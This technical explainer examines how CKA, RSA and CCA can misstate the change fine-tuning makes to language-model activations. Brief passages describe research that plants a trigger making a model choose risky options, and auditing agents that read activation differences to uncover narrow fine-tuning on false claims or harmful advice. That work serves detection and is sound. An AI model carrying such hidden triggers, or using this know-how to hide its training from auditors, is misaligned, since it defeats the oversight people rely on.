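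Wu's measurements show that fine-tuning can substantially change a model's activations even on inputs from outside the training tasks. Wu trained a 48-layer language model on seven tasks in sequence, then gave it math and code inputs that belonged to none of them. When Wu used one small add-on to the weights (a LoRA adapter, explained below) for all seven tasks, the activations changed by 97% of their original size on the math inputs and 39% on the code inputs.

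In another version, Wu trained only a memory table inside the model. The table stores vectors that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens and adds to its activations near the bottom of the network. The changes were 26% on math and 15% on code. If the model looks up no rewritten rows for an input, its activations for that input stay exactly the same at every layer, since all the other weights are frozen. The all-or-nothing result can therefore hold in a deep network, but only because this kind of training confines the change to rows of one table that many inputs never use. Inputs from earlier tasks, which often shared rows with later tasks, drifted about as much as they did with the adapter.

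### Low-rank updates

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap and very common way to fine-tune large models. It keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, so the layer's output becomes

Wx + BAx

The matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, where r, the rank, is small. B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. If Ax = 0, that change is zero, so the layer's output for x is the same as before.

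Lee, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression*, measured how much of a typical input the matrix A discards. They fine-tuned vision models with a rank of 16 in layers 768 units wide, so A responds to only about 2.1% of the independent directions in the input space. For each input, they divided the length of the part that A maps to zero by the length of the whole input. A ratio of 1 means that the update has no effect on that input at this layer. A randomly chosen direction would have a ratio of about 0.99.

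A ratio of 0.99 still lets through a component with 14% of the input's length, and B can amplify it. The ratio also fell steadily during fine-tuning on both image classification and depth estimation. This may be because the gradient for A is also built from the training inputs, so training turns A toward them. Within a single task, test images with lower ratios were classified more accurately, so the update affects some inputs more than others even there.

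Plain gradient descent on W doesn't change a layer's output for an input u that is orthogonal to all of the layer's training inputs, but LoRA usually does. LoRA training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Training doesn't change Au, but Au is almost never zero to begin with, so the output for u starts to change as soon as B does. Which inputs stay in place under LoRA therefore depends partly on chance. This is especially true of LoRA-FA, a variant discussed in *CARE-LoRA* (2026). LoRA-FA never trains A, so A's random starting values permanently fix the directions to which the update can respond.

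Some researchers choose those directions deliberately. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) describes a method that initializes A in directions where activations on general-knowledge text are close to zero, so the layer's output on such text barely changes. *AlphaEdit* (2024) applies the same idea to correcting individual facts in a language model. It removes any part of the weight change that would act on a set of inputs whose outputs should stay the same.

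Real inputs are rarely exactly orthogonal to a weight update, as *AlphaEdit* illustrates. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the activations on the preserved inputs typically span the whole space, so any nonzero update affects at least some of them. *AlphaEdit* therefore treats directions with very little activity as if they had none, which means each edit slightly disturbs the preserved inputs. Over 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the disturbance kept growing and often exceeded that of methods without this protection.

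### When the movement shows up in CKA

Task inputs move the most, but they do not always give the lowest similarity score, as a two-feature example shows.

Suppose a layer has two features, one that responds to dosage instructions and one that responds to formal language. Fine-tuning on pharmacy leaflets multiplies the dosage feature by 3 and leaves the formality feature unchanged, so inputs whose dosage feature is zero do not move. This is a LoRA update of rank 1, in which A picks out the dosage feature and B adds twice its value back.

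Over some set of probe inputs, let the dosage feature have variance a and the formality feature variance b in the base model, and let the two be uncorrelated with averages of zero. All three covariance matrices in the CKA formula then have zeros off the diagonal:

- The base model's own covariances are a and b, so the norm of that matrix is √(a² + b²).
- The fine-tuned model's are 9a and b, because tripling a feature multiplies its variance by 9. The norm is √(81a² + b²).
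- The covariances between the two models are 3a and b, and the sum of their squares is 9a² + b².

Putting these into the formula gives

CKA = (9a² + b²) / √((a² + b²)(81a² + b²))

The table gives the score for each of four sets of probe inputs. It also gives the typical distance the activations moved, as a fraction of their typical size in the base model.

| Variance of the changed feature (a) | Variance of the unchanged feature (b) | Relative movement | CKA |
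|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.99996 |

The first row could be ordinary web text, which varies in formality but rarely mentions doses. The change hardly shows because these inputs hardly use the feature that changed. The last row could be a set of pharmacy leaflets, all equally formal but with very different amounts of dosage information. These inputs moved the most, but the score is almost exactly 1 because nearly all of their variation lies along the dosage feature. Tripling that feature is almost the same as multiplying all the activations by 3, and CKA ignores overall scale.

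The score is lowest when the probe inputs vary along both features, because fine-tuning then changes the balance between them. In this example, 0.60 is the lowest score for any mix of variances. If fine-tuning instead multiplies the feature by a factor c greater than 1, the lowest possible score is 2c/(c² + 1), which occurs when the changed feature has 1/c times the variance of the unchanged one. For a factor of 10, the minimum is about 0.20, when the changed feature has variance 1 and the unchanged one has variance 10. So as the change gets stronger, the probe inputs that give the lowest score vary less along the changed feature, and they may look more like general text than task text.

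BERT's lower similarity on its own task text would correspond to a move from the first row to one of the middle rows. LLaMA's lower score on web text than on math problems would fit a move from a middle row toward the last. There is no direct evidence that this happened to LLaMA, but the reversal doesn't have to mean that training changed its activations more on web text.

A measure of relative movement, like the one in the table, would have shown the change in the leaflets. Wu uses such a measure for the main result and reports CKA only as a supplement, because CKA does not detect rescaling or rotation.

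## Can fine-tuning leave a mark on unrelated text that a similarity score misses?

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in the same direction for every text, and CKA doesn't detect this shift because centering removes it. If a model fine-tuned on pharmacy leaflets has a CKA of 0.99 with the original model on Wikipedia, fine-tuning may still have changed its activations on ordinary text. In many narrowly fine-tuned models, the shared shift is enough to reveal what the training data was about.

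### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that repeat a false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F.
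- Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance.
- Six had trained on a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word.
- One had trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model before and after this training. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the middle layer's activations before training from those after, then averaged the differences over all the samples. This gave them five vectors per model.

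The researchers read these vectors in two main ways. With a method called Patchscope, they rescaled a vector, put it in place of one token's activation in a short prompt, and looked at which words the model predicted next. For one cake model, the top predictions included "Culinary" and "masterful". A language model judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the training data at the best of the five positions. The researchers also added each vector to the model's activations while it answered everyday prompts, a technique called steering. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

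To test how much the vectors reveal, they asked an agent based on GPT-5 to identify what each model had trained on. Some agents saw the Patchscope and steering results, while others could only chat with the two versions of the model. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5. A 2 required roughly the right topic or a similarly broad insight, and a 4 or 5 required more specific details.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
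|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The researchers suspected a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with its value from the earlier version. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models they tested. On web text, it made predictions better in two models and slightly worse in the third, though no worse than resetting a control direction did.

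Mixing web pages into the training data weakened the mark. Adding one page for every ten synthetic documents reduced it substantially, and at a ratio of one to one, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false claims less well, especially a small Llama model. When the researchers mixed ordinary chat data into the bad-advice training, some of the mark remained, and the models still behaved harmfully.

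### Why CKA misses a shared push

Let B(x) be the base model's activation on input x, and F(x) the fine-tuned model's. The difference between them always splits into two parts:

F(x) = B(x) + m + r(x)

Here m is the average difference over the probe inputs, and r(x) is whatever is left for a particular input, so r averages to zero. The average of F is the average of B plus m. Subtracting the averages, as CKA does, gives

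F(x) − F̄ = B(x) − B̄ + r(x)

The shift m has disappeared, so only r can lower the score. If r is zero for every input, CKA is exactly 1, however large m is. In the earlier simplified case, where the leftover change is random and CKA = v / (v + s), a leftover variance equal to 1% of the original variance gives a score of 0.99 for any m.

RSA with cosine similarities can detect the shift. In the first example, the base activations were (3, 1) for the river sentence, (1, 1) for the court sentence and (2, 4) for the tablets sentence. Suppose fine-tuning raises unit 1 by 5 on all three and changes nothing else.

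| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| River and court | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| River and tablets | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Court and tablets | 0.95 | 0.94 |

CKA is exactly 1, but the correlation between the two columns of cosines is only 0.47. Merchant and colleagues used cosine RSA on BERT, so a shared shift may have contributed to the changes they found on Wikipedia. Runwal and colleagues used CKA, which would not have detected such a shift.

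But cosine RSA doesn't always detect a shift. Suppose all the base activations have the same length L, and the shift has length μ and is perpendicular to all of them. Each cosine c then becomes (L²c + μ²) / (L² + μ²). This is a linear function of c with positive slope, so the correlation between the two tables is still exactly 1.

A more direct option is to take the cosine between the two models' activations on the same token. This doesn't remove the shift, but the cosine can be high even when the change is substantial. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on four separate tasks and found cosines of at least 0.96 on held-out task inputs. At a cosine of 0.96, the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% of the new activation's length.

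Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Similarity between the feature lists fell as low as 0.557. Part of this drop may come from the autoencoder's thresholds, since a small change in an activation can switch a feature on or off.

### How much of the mark is a mean shift?

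The agents' success depended on mean shifts. At a fixed token position, the average that Minder and colleagues computed is exactly the vector m that centering removes. If a researcher computed CKA on the third token of each of the same web texts, for example, the vector that revealed the cake training could not affect the score.

Some of the signal would remain if the researcher combined tokens from several positions in one representation matrix. Centering would then subtract a single average for all positions, leaving any differences between the positions' shifts. In a discussion under their 2025 LessWrong post on the work, one of the researchers reported that, in one cake model, the average difference on the first token was notably unlike the others, while those at later positions became similar. Most of the remaining signal would therefore come from the first token, which behaves unusually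 in many language models.

The same researcher described the mark as mostly independent of context because it was an average over 10,000 unrelated texts, but an average can't show this. If fine-tuning moved half of the texts by 2 units and left the rest alone, the average shift would be 1 unit, and every text would differ from it by 1 unit. To show that the shift is nearly constant, the researchers would need to report the size of r as well as m. Their test of resetting one direction doesn't separate the two either, because it removes all of the change along that direction, including any part that varies from text to text.

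Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used LoRA to fine-tune a single layer of Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, such as always choosing the riskier of two options. They then recorded the vector that the LoRA update added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the vectors from both texts lay along the same line.

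This shows that the update's direction is nearly constant, but not that its size is, because Wang and colleagues compared the absolute values of cosines, which ignore length and sign. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that, in image models, a rank-1 LoRA update adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. The average of that number produces a mean shift, and its variation from input to input produces an r that CKA can detect.

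Chopra's results suggest that r is not negligible, at least on task inputs. After Chopra subtracted the average difference, a single direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the remaining variance at layer 7 on three of the tasks, but only 17% to 33% at layer 22. So at layer 22, the input-dependent part of the change varied along more than one direction. These percentages don't measure how large that part was compared with the average difference.

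A pure shift can still change behavior a lot. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning on math with a version that trains only vectors added to the activations, and reports similar improvements for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. This may help explain why reinforcement learning made LLaMA much better at math while hardly changing its CKA, though Runwal and colleagues did not report the average difference. Later nonlinear layers can also turn a vector added at one layer into a change that differs between inputs, so CKA could still fall in those layers.

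### What counts as unrelated text?

Web text and synthetic documents about cakes seem unrelated, but any two texts have something in common inside a network. Write an activation entering a layer as x = x̄ + d, where x̄ is the average over the probe inputs and d is what distinguishes this one. A weight update ΔW then changes the layer's output by

ΔWx = ΔWx̄ + ΔWd

The first term is the same for every input, so it is a mean shift. It is zero only if the update doesn't act on the average activation, which is unlikely when the training inputs share that average. This is why the earlier result that orthogonal inputs don't move gives little protection in practice. The second term depends on how much the input resembles the training inputs in other ways.

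Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, varied how closely invented place names resembled real ones while keeping the topic and format fixed. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model thousands of invented facts about which country a place is in. In one condition, the places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and in the other they had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers then tested the model on facts about real places that it had known before fine-tuning and that were not in the training data.

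They also measured how far the activations for these held-out places moved, as 1 minus the cosine between the activations before and after training. They read the activations at the last token of each name, in the middle layer. With 10,000 invented facts, this drift reached about 5% within the first pass through the training data in both conditions. It then stopped growing with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with realistic names.

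Kaplan and colleagues attribute the first 5% to learning the question-and-answer format. This is plausible because that 5% appeared early and in both conditions. The rest can't come from the topic or the format, since these were the same for both kinds of name. It appears to depend on how similarly the model represents the new and old places.

Two intermediate conditions support this. In these, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. In the table, similarity is the average cosine between the invented names and real cities in the last layer, before any fine-tuning.

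| Invented names | Similarity to real cities in the base model | Drop in accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 percentage points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented facts, the drop grew to 39 points for realistic names and stayed at about 4 for random identifiers. Using real countries, invented countries or random codes as the answers made little difference.

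Topic alone is a poor guide to which inputs are unrelated. A question about Milan has the same topic as one about "Loc_fcfb46ee", but training on the second barely affects the answer to the first. A shared format can also change activations, even when the names have little in common. Overlap in the base model's activations is a better guide, and researchers can measure it before fine-tuning. But overlap is a matter of degree, and even the random identifiers had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities.

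Kaplan and colleagues also argue that the held-out places moved relative to one another, rather than all shifting in the same way. They cite the cosines between pairs of places, which changed by about 0.07 on average under ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 under a method designed to limit forgetting. But moving every activation by the same vector also changes cosines, by 0.11 on average in the river, court and tablets example. Centering the activations before taking the cosines would show whether the places moved relative to one another.

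### What a high score on general text rules out

With enough inputs, a CKA close to 1 on Wikipedia is good evidence that fine-tuning did not greatly rearrange Wikipedia texts relative to one another, at the layer and token positions measured. But CKA does not detect a shift that is the same for every text. To check for one, a researcher can take the activations already collected for CKA, subtract one model's average activation from the other's, and compare the length of the difference with the typical length of an activation.

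Comparing the models on general text also can't rule out a change that appears only on inputs missing from the sample. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Ordinary web text would almost never contain the trigger. They could also produce this behavior by adding one fixed vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and accuracy on new examples of the task was close to 100%. At the point where the vector is added, it shifts the activations of both kinds of prompt by exactly the same amount, so CKA on the last token is 1 even if the probe inputs include both kinds. The vector's effect on the two kinds of prompt differs only in later layers, possibly because it makes the last token attend to the trigger when there is one.

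Failing to find a readable mark is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little. Minder and colleagues found almost no readable traces when they compared three base models with their chat versions, even though chat training changes a model's behavior far more broadly than training on documents about cakes does. Chat training data is so varied that there may be no single topic for an average difference to reveal. *Diff Mining*, which compares the two models' output scores for each possible next token, can also identify training objectives from unrelated text, so a researcher who finds nothing in the activations could try it too.

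## Can the structure of the inputs make two different networks look alike?

CKA can be high even when the activations for every text have shifted by the same amount. It can also be high mostly because of how the inputs are structured. Suppose the probe inputs are ten nearly identical weather reports and ten nearly identical court notices. Almost any network, trained or not, will produce similar activations for two texts with almost the same words. Both models' input-by-input similarity tables will then show the same two groups, so CKA, which compares those tables, will be high.

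This matters because researchers often treat a high score as evidence that fine-tuning preserved something. Li and colleagues interpret a CKA of 1 as an unchanged layer. Gain and colleagues take the near-perfect scores in the early layers of their translation models to confirm that fine-tuning largely preserved how those layers encode words. Those scores are weak evidence for this if two unrelated networks would also score near 1 on the same sentences. The conclusion may well be right anyway, since a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model.

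### Why random networks can agree

In a layer of p units with random weights that average zero and have variance σ², each unit computes the dot product of an input x and its own weight vector w. The table entry for two inputs x and x′ is the sum of (w·x)(w·x′) over all the units. Each term averages σ²(x·x′), so the entry averages pσ²(x·x′). A second layer with different random weights has the same average. With enough units, both tables are close to a multiple of the table of dot products between the raw inputs, and the multiple doesn't affect CKA.

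How many units are enough depends on the effective dimension of the inputs, D, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of their variance. It equals the squared sum of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If all the variance lies along one line, D is 1, and if it is spread evenly over 50 directions, D is 50. For two random linear layers and a large sample of inputs,

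CKA ≈ p / (p + D)

Two random layers of 100 units would score about 0.96 on inputs with an effective dimension of 4, but only 0.50 on inputs with an effective dimension of 100. So inputs that vary in few directions can raise the score. Math problems with little variance lowered the score in the earlier example because fine-tuning added a fixed amount of random noise. Here each layer only transforms the inputs, so when the inputs vary less, the layers' outputs do too.

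Real networks show a similar effect. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a normal CIFAR-10 classifier with an untrained network and with one that had memorized random labels. CKA was high in the early layers, even though the networks' filters looked very different. Simple classifiers trained on the activations confirmed that the features were not equally useful.

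### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed removing the inputs' contribution before computing the score. They illustrated the problem with the first layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and 20 images from CIFAR-10. They made two randomized networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a pretrained one. CKA between these two was 0.99, while CKA between the pretrained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was only 0.95. (Using so few images also pushes CKA up, but that is a separate problem with its own correction.)

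Their method has five steps:

1. For each network, make the table K of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs.
2. Make the same kind of table, K⁰, from the raw inputs, such as pixel values.
3. Find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits K. The multiplier is α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².
4. Subtract it, which leaves dK = K − αK⁰.
5. Remove any negative eigenvalues from dK and rescale it, because no set of activations could produce a table with negative eigenvalues. Then compute CKA from the two adjusted tables.

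Cui and colleagues call the result deconfounded CKA. It was 0.43 for the randomized networks and 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned ones, reversing the original order, in which the randomized networks scored higher.

The reversal is easier to understand if we treat each centered table as one long list of numbers. CKA is then the cosine between the two lists. If a and b are the cosines of the two tables with K⁰, steps 3 and 4 turn the score into

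(CKA − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For example, suppose two tables have a cosine of 0.99 with each other and with K⁰. Their adjusted score is 0.50, because nearly everything they share comes from the inputs. If two other tables have a cosine of 0.95 with each other but only 0.90 with K⁰, their adjusted score is 0.74.

Cui and colleagues also ran larger tests, in which they checked each score against a result they had reason to expect:

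| Test | Measure of success | CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling trained image networks from random ones | Share of trained pairs that scored clearly above random pairs | 24% | 50% |
| Ranking networks by how much noise their weights contain, across 19 kinds of distorted images | Share of comparisons ranked clearly and correctly | 18% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on photos, clip art, sketches and doodles | Rank correlation with how close the new images are to the original data | 0.68 | 0.75 |
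| Fine-tuning on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian | Rank correlation with how close the language is to English | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Predicting which image networks are similarly accurate on distorted images | Rank correlation | 0.139 | 0.145 |

In the first test, the improvement came from the third and fourth of the network's eight blocks of layers, where deconfounded CKA identified every trained pair and ordinary CKA identified none. Neither method identified any pairs from the fifth block on. The improvement in the last test was tiny.

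The language test is the most relevant to text models. Cui and colleagues started with XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on 100 languages, with English making up the largest share. They fine-tuned separate copies, each on one language, to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. They expected the Russian copy to have changed most, but its CKA with the original model was surprisingly high. They attribute this to the Russian sentences they used to compute the score.

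This explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. Cui and colleagues had no independent measure of how much each copy had changed, and each rank correlation covers only four languages. They also tested each copy on its own language, much as Goerttler and Obermayer tested each image classifier on its own task. Running all four copies on the same sentences would have removed the differences between datasets more simply.

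The method also assumes that the inputs' similarity adds to the table in a fixed proportion, separately from whatever the network contributes. Cui and colleagues found that more complicated formulas fitted no better, but they acknowledge that the two contributions may not separate as cleanly in deeper layers. They found that subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input's helped in deeper layers, but this also removes what all the earlier layers contributed.

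The other assumption is that the researcher has a meaningful measure of similarity between raw inputs. For images, pixel values are at least a natural choice. A language model receives text as a list of token ID numbers, which are arbitrary labels, so token 500 is no more like token 501 than it is like token 9,000. A researcher could count shared words or compare sentence vectors from another model, but each would subtract something different. Cui and colleagues don't explain in their main text which measure they used for the language test.

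### Different features that occur together

Subtracting input similarity may not help when two networks rely on different features that tend to appear together. Haydn Jones's blog post *a better index of similarity* gives the example of one network with a unit that detects cat ears and another with a unit that detects cat tails. Most photos with ears also have tails, so the units tend to activate together. For two single units, CKA is the squared correlation between their activations, so a correlation of 0.95 gives a score of 0.90, even though the units detect different features.

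Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used image inversion to separate such features. The blog post illustrates the procedure with photos of a toucan and a cat. The researcher gradually adjusts the toucan's pixels until one network's activations in the layer before the output match those for the cat. If that network uses only tails to recognize cats, the result should be a toucan with a cat's tail and no cat ears. The tail unit responds to this image, but the other network's ear unit does not. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of photos and computes CKA on the new images.

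Across nine kinds of image networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photos and much lower on inverted images.

However, these images are quite artificial. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* that inverted images from ordinary networks look almost the same to a person as the starting photo. In the example, the toucan would still look like an ordinary toucan. The low scores may therefore come from faint patterns that only one network responds to, rather than from recognizable parts such as ears and tails. Recognizable parts did appear in inverted images from networks trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to an image.

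The results also depended on the dataset. Jones and colleagues had found that networks become more similar as they become more resistant to such changes. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found the same trend with ordinary ImageNet photos, but it was mostly absent for networks trained and tested on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With inverted images, the trend held for all three datasets.

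The same thing could happen in fine-tuning. Suppose a unit in the base model responds to the names of drugs, and fine-tuning on pharmacy leaflets makes it respond to instructions instead. Drug names and instructions usually appear together in leaflets, so CKA on leaflets could stay high. Sentences that give an instruction or mention a drug, but not both, would reveal the change. Examples are "Take the second exit" and "The study compared two antibiotics". Text is hard to adjust gradually, unlike pixels, but researchers can write such sentences by hand.

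### Mimic and modulation effects in RSA

RSA has the same weakness. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated it in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2023) with copies of VGG-16, another standard image network. They trained one copy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on images that each had a single added pixel, whose position indicated the class. The second copy classified images perfectly with the pixel but did little better than chance without it. An earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), reports that both copies began with weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they were two fine-tuned versions of the same kind of base model.

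Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that classes with similar activations in the ordinary copy had pixels close together. The RSA score between the two copies was then about as high as between two ordinarily trained networks on images containing the pixel, but low on images without it. They call the match on images with the pixel a mimic effect, in which two systems that use different features arrange the inputs in the same way. When they placed the pixels without regard to the ordinary copy's activations, the score was much lower even on images that contained them.

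They used a simpler simulation to show what they call a modulation effect, in which the score between two fixed systems changes with the inputs. Each system takes points on a plane. In one, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them, and in the other, on the angle between them as seen from the origin. For one set of points, larger distances went with wider angles, and the two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. For another set, distance and angle did not go together, and the correlation was low. The gap between Granite's scores on math problems and on Wikipedia is another example of this effect.

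Dujmović and colleagues added the misleading pixels themselves, so their results don't show that features in ordinary datasets mimic each other this closely. But they also tested a less contrived arrangement, in which the pixel positions followed only the general categories of the images, such as animate or inanimate and face or body. A network that relied on these pixels matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Color, texture and shape may all follow such categories to some extent, so it's plausible that natural features mimic each other too.

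When a model is compared before and after fine-tuning, a mimic effect is most likely to mislead on task inputs. If the training data contains a giveaway and the model has learned to use it, held-out examples from the same dataset will probably contain it too. The similarity score could then stay high on task text and fall only on texts without the giveaway.

### When a few inputs dominate

A subset of the inputs can also lower the score, even when most of the arrangement stays the same. Davari and colleagues considered what happens when one model's activations are a copy of the other's, except that a fraction q of the inputs have all moved by the same vector. As that vector grows, CKA approaches

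(q / (1 − q)) × (‖μ‖² / L²) × √D

Here μ is the average original activation of the inputs that moved, L² is the average squared length of all the original activations, and D is their effective dimension. Both averages use centered activations. Davari and colleagues write an equivalent formula in terms of the inputs that stayed in place. If only a few inputs moved, q is small and the limit is usually close to zero.

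They illustrated this with 20,000 artificial points in two neighboring cubes. When they moved one cube away from the other without changing the arrangement of points within either cube, CKA fell below 0.2. In a real CIFAR-10 network, they moved the activations for one class in a direction that didn't affect a linear classifier. CKA fell to almost zero, although the same classifier was still over 90% accurate on both versions.

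*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a low CKA as "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how the samples relate to one another. The two cubes show that the change need not be fundamental. CKA correctly detected a change, but only the distance between two otherwise intact groups had changed.

Davari and colleagues also found that moving a single image out of 10,000 could drastically lower CKA, but only if the image moved very far. An extreme input that both models share can instead raise CKA. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant images produced the high similarity between the later layers of large networks.

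### Mixing task and general inputs

If a researcher combines task and general inputs to get one balanced score, the mixture will contain two groups, like the two cubes, and its CKA can differ greatly from the CKA on either group alone.

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations of every task input and leaves the activations of general inputs unchanged. CKA between the original and fine-tuned networks is exactly 1 on either group alone, because centering removes the vector. In a mixed set, centering subtracts one average from both groups, so the shift of one group relative to the other remains.

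To see how much this matters, suppose that the two groups have the same average and the same covariances in the base model, and that the vector points in a direction the base activations don't use. Let q be the fraction of task inputs, and let the vector be r times as long as a typical base activation after centering. The CKA formula then gives

CKA = 1 / √(1 + r⁴q²(1 − q)²D)

With an effective dimension of 100 and a vector as long as a typical activation (r = 1), the scores are:

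| Share of task inputs | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 |

By the same formula, the activation for one text in a set of 10,000 would have to move by about 32 times the length of a typical activation to lower CKA to 0.71.

Mixing two groups of inputs can also hide a large change. Suppose that each group's activations have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and that fine-tuning adds unrelated random changes of the same size. CKA on either group alone is 0.50. Suppose also that the groups' average activations are 20 units apart, twice the typical distance between an input's activations and its group's average, and that fine-tuning preserves this gap. CKA on an even mixture of the groups is then 0.99, because the gap accounts for so much of the covariance that the changes within each group hardly affect the score.

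Computing a separate score for each group is safer, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) does for sequences from a whole grammar and sequences from one part of it. But separate scores can't show whether one group's activations moved relative to the other's. To check, a researcher can compare the distance between the two groups' average activations before and after fine-tuning.

### Is input structure part of the representation?

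One objection to deconfounding is that it may remove real information about what a layer represents. A layer that gives similar activations to similar sentences represents their similarity, which another layer could have discarded. On this view, a CKA of 0.99 between two random networks is accurate, because the networks arrange the images in almost the same way.

Deconfounding can even hide a change that fine-tuning caused. Suppose the base model's table is K⁰ + R, where R is learned structure that is unrelated to K⁰ and equally large. Fine-tuning makes the layer much less sensitive to surface similarity, so its table becomes 0.2K⁰ + R. Ordinary CKA between the two tables is 0.83. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of K⁰ from each table leaves R, so deconfounded CKA is exactly 1.

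Cui and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that input similarity may be worth keeping in some neuroscience studies and that ordinary CKA is meaningful when all the networks use data from a single domain. They recommend deconfounding mainly for comparisons across domains.

Dujmović and colleagues discuss a philosophical version of the objection, in which a representation consists entirely of the relations among a system's internal states. On this view, two systems that arrange the inputs in the same way have the same representation by definition. They reply that the arrangement still depends on which inputs the researcher chose. They add that most psychologists and neuroscientists want to know which properties of the world a system responds to, which the arrangement alone can't show. Similarly, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues that standard alignment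 scores can't distinguish networks that share circuits, the internal computations that produce a network's outputs, from networks whose combined outputs merely look the same.

The objection is convincing if the researcher only wants to describe how a layer arranges a particular set of texts, because ordinary CKA does that and subtracting input similarity would measure something else. The objection is much less convincing if the researcher wants to conclude that fine-tuning preserved what the layer had learned, because a layer that had learned nothing might get the same score.

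A researcher can check how much the structure of the inputs contributes to the similarity by computing CKA between the base model and a randomly initialized network of the same design on the same inputs. If that score is 0.60, a score of 0.98 between the base and fine-tuned models shows that they share much more than the structure of the inputs. But the same 0.98 is little evidence that fine-tuning preserved anything the base model had learned if the random network scores 0.97.

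## How many inputs are enough for a layer of a given width?

A high score can also come from using too few inputs. Cui and colleagues used only 20 images when they found a CKA of 0.99 between two randomized networks. With so few, CKA can be high even for two layers whose activations are unrelated. For CCA, the number of inputs needed depends on the width of the layer. For CKA, it depends on the effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the width.

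### CCA needs far more inputs than units

After centering, a unit's activations over n inputs are a list of n numbers that add up to zero. All possible lists of this kind form a space of n − 1 dimensions. A layer with p units has p lists, and CCA compares the space spanned by the base model's lists with the space spanned by the fine-tuned model's.

If p is at least n − 1 and both matrices have full rank (no avoidable redundancy among the lists), both sets of lists span the whole space. CCA can then match any weighted sum of base units exactly with a weighted sum of fine-tuned units, so every canonical correlation is 1. In the three-sentence example, n − 1 and p are both 2, so CCA would give 1 for almost any pair of two-unit layers.

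Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same value to every full-rank representation whose width is at least the number of inputs. A variant of CCA with this invariance therefore cannot distinguish between such representations.

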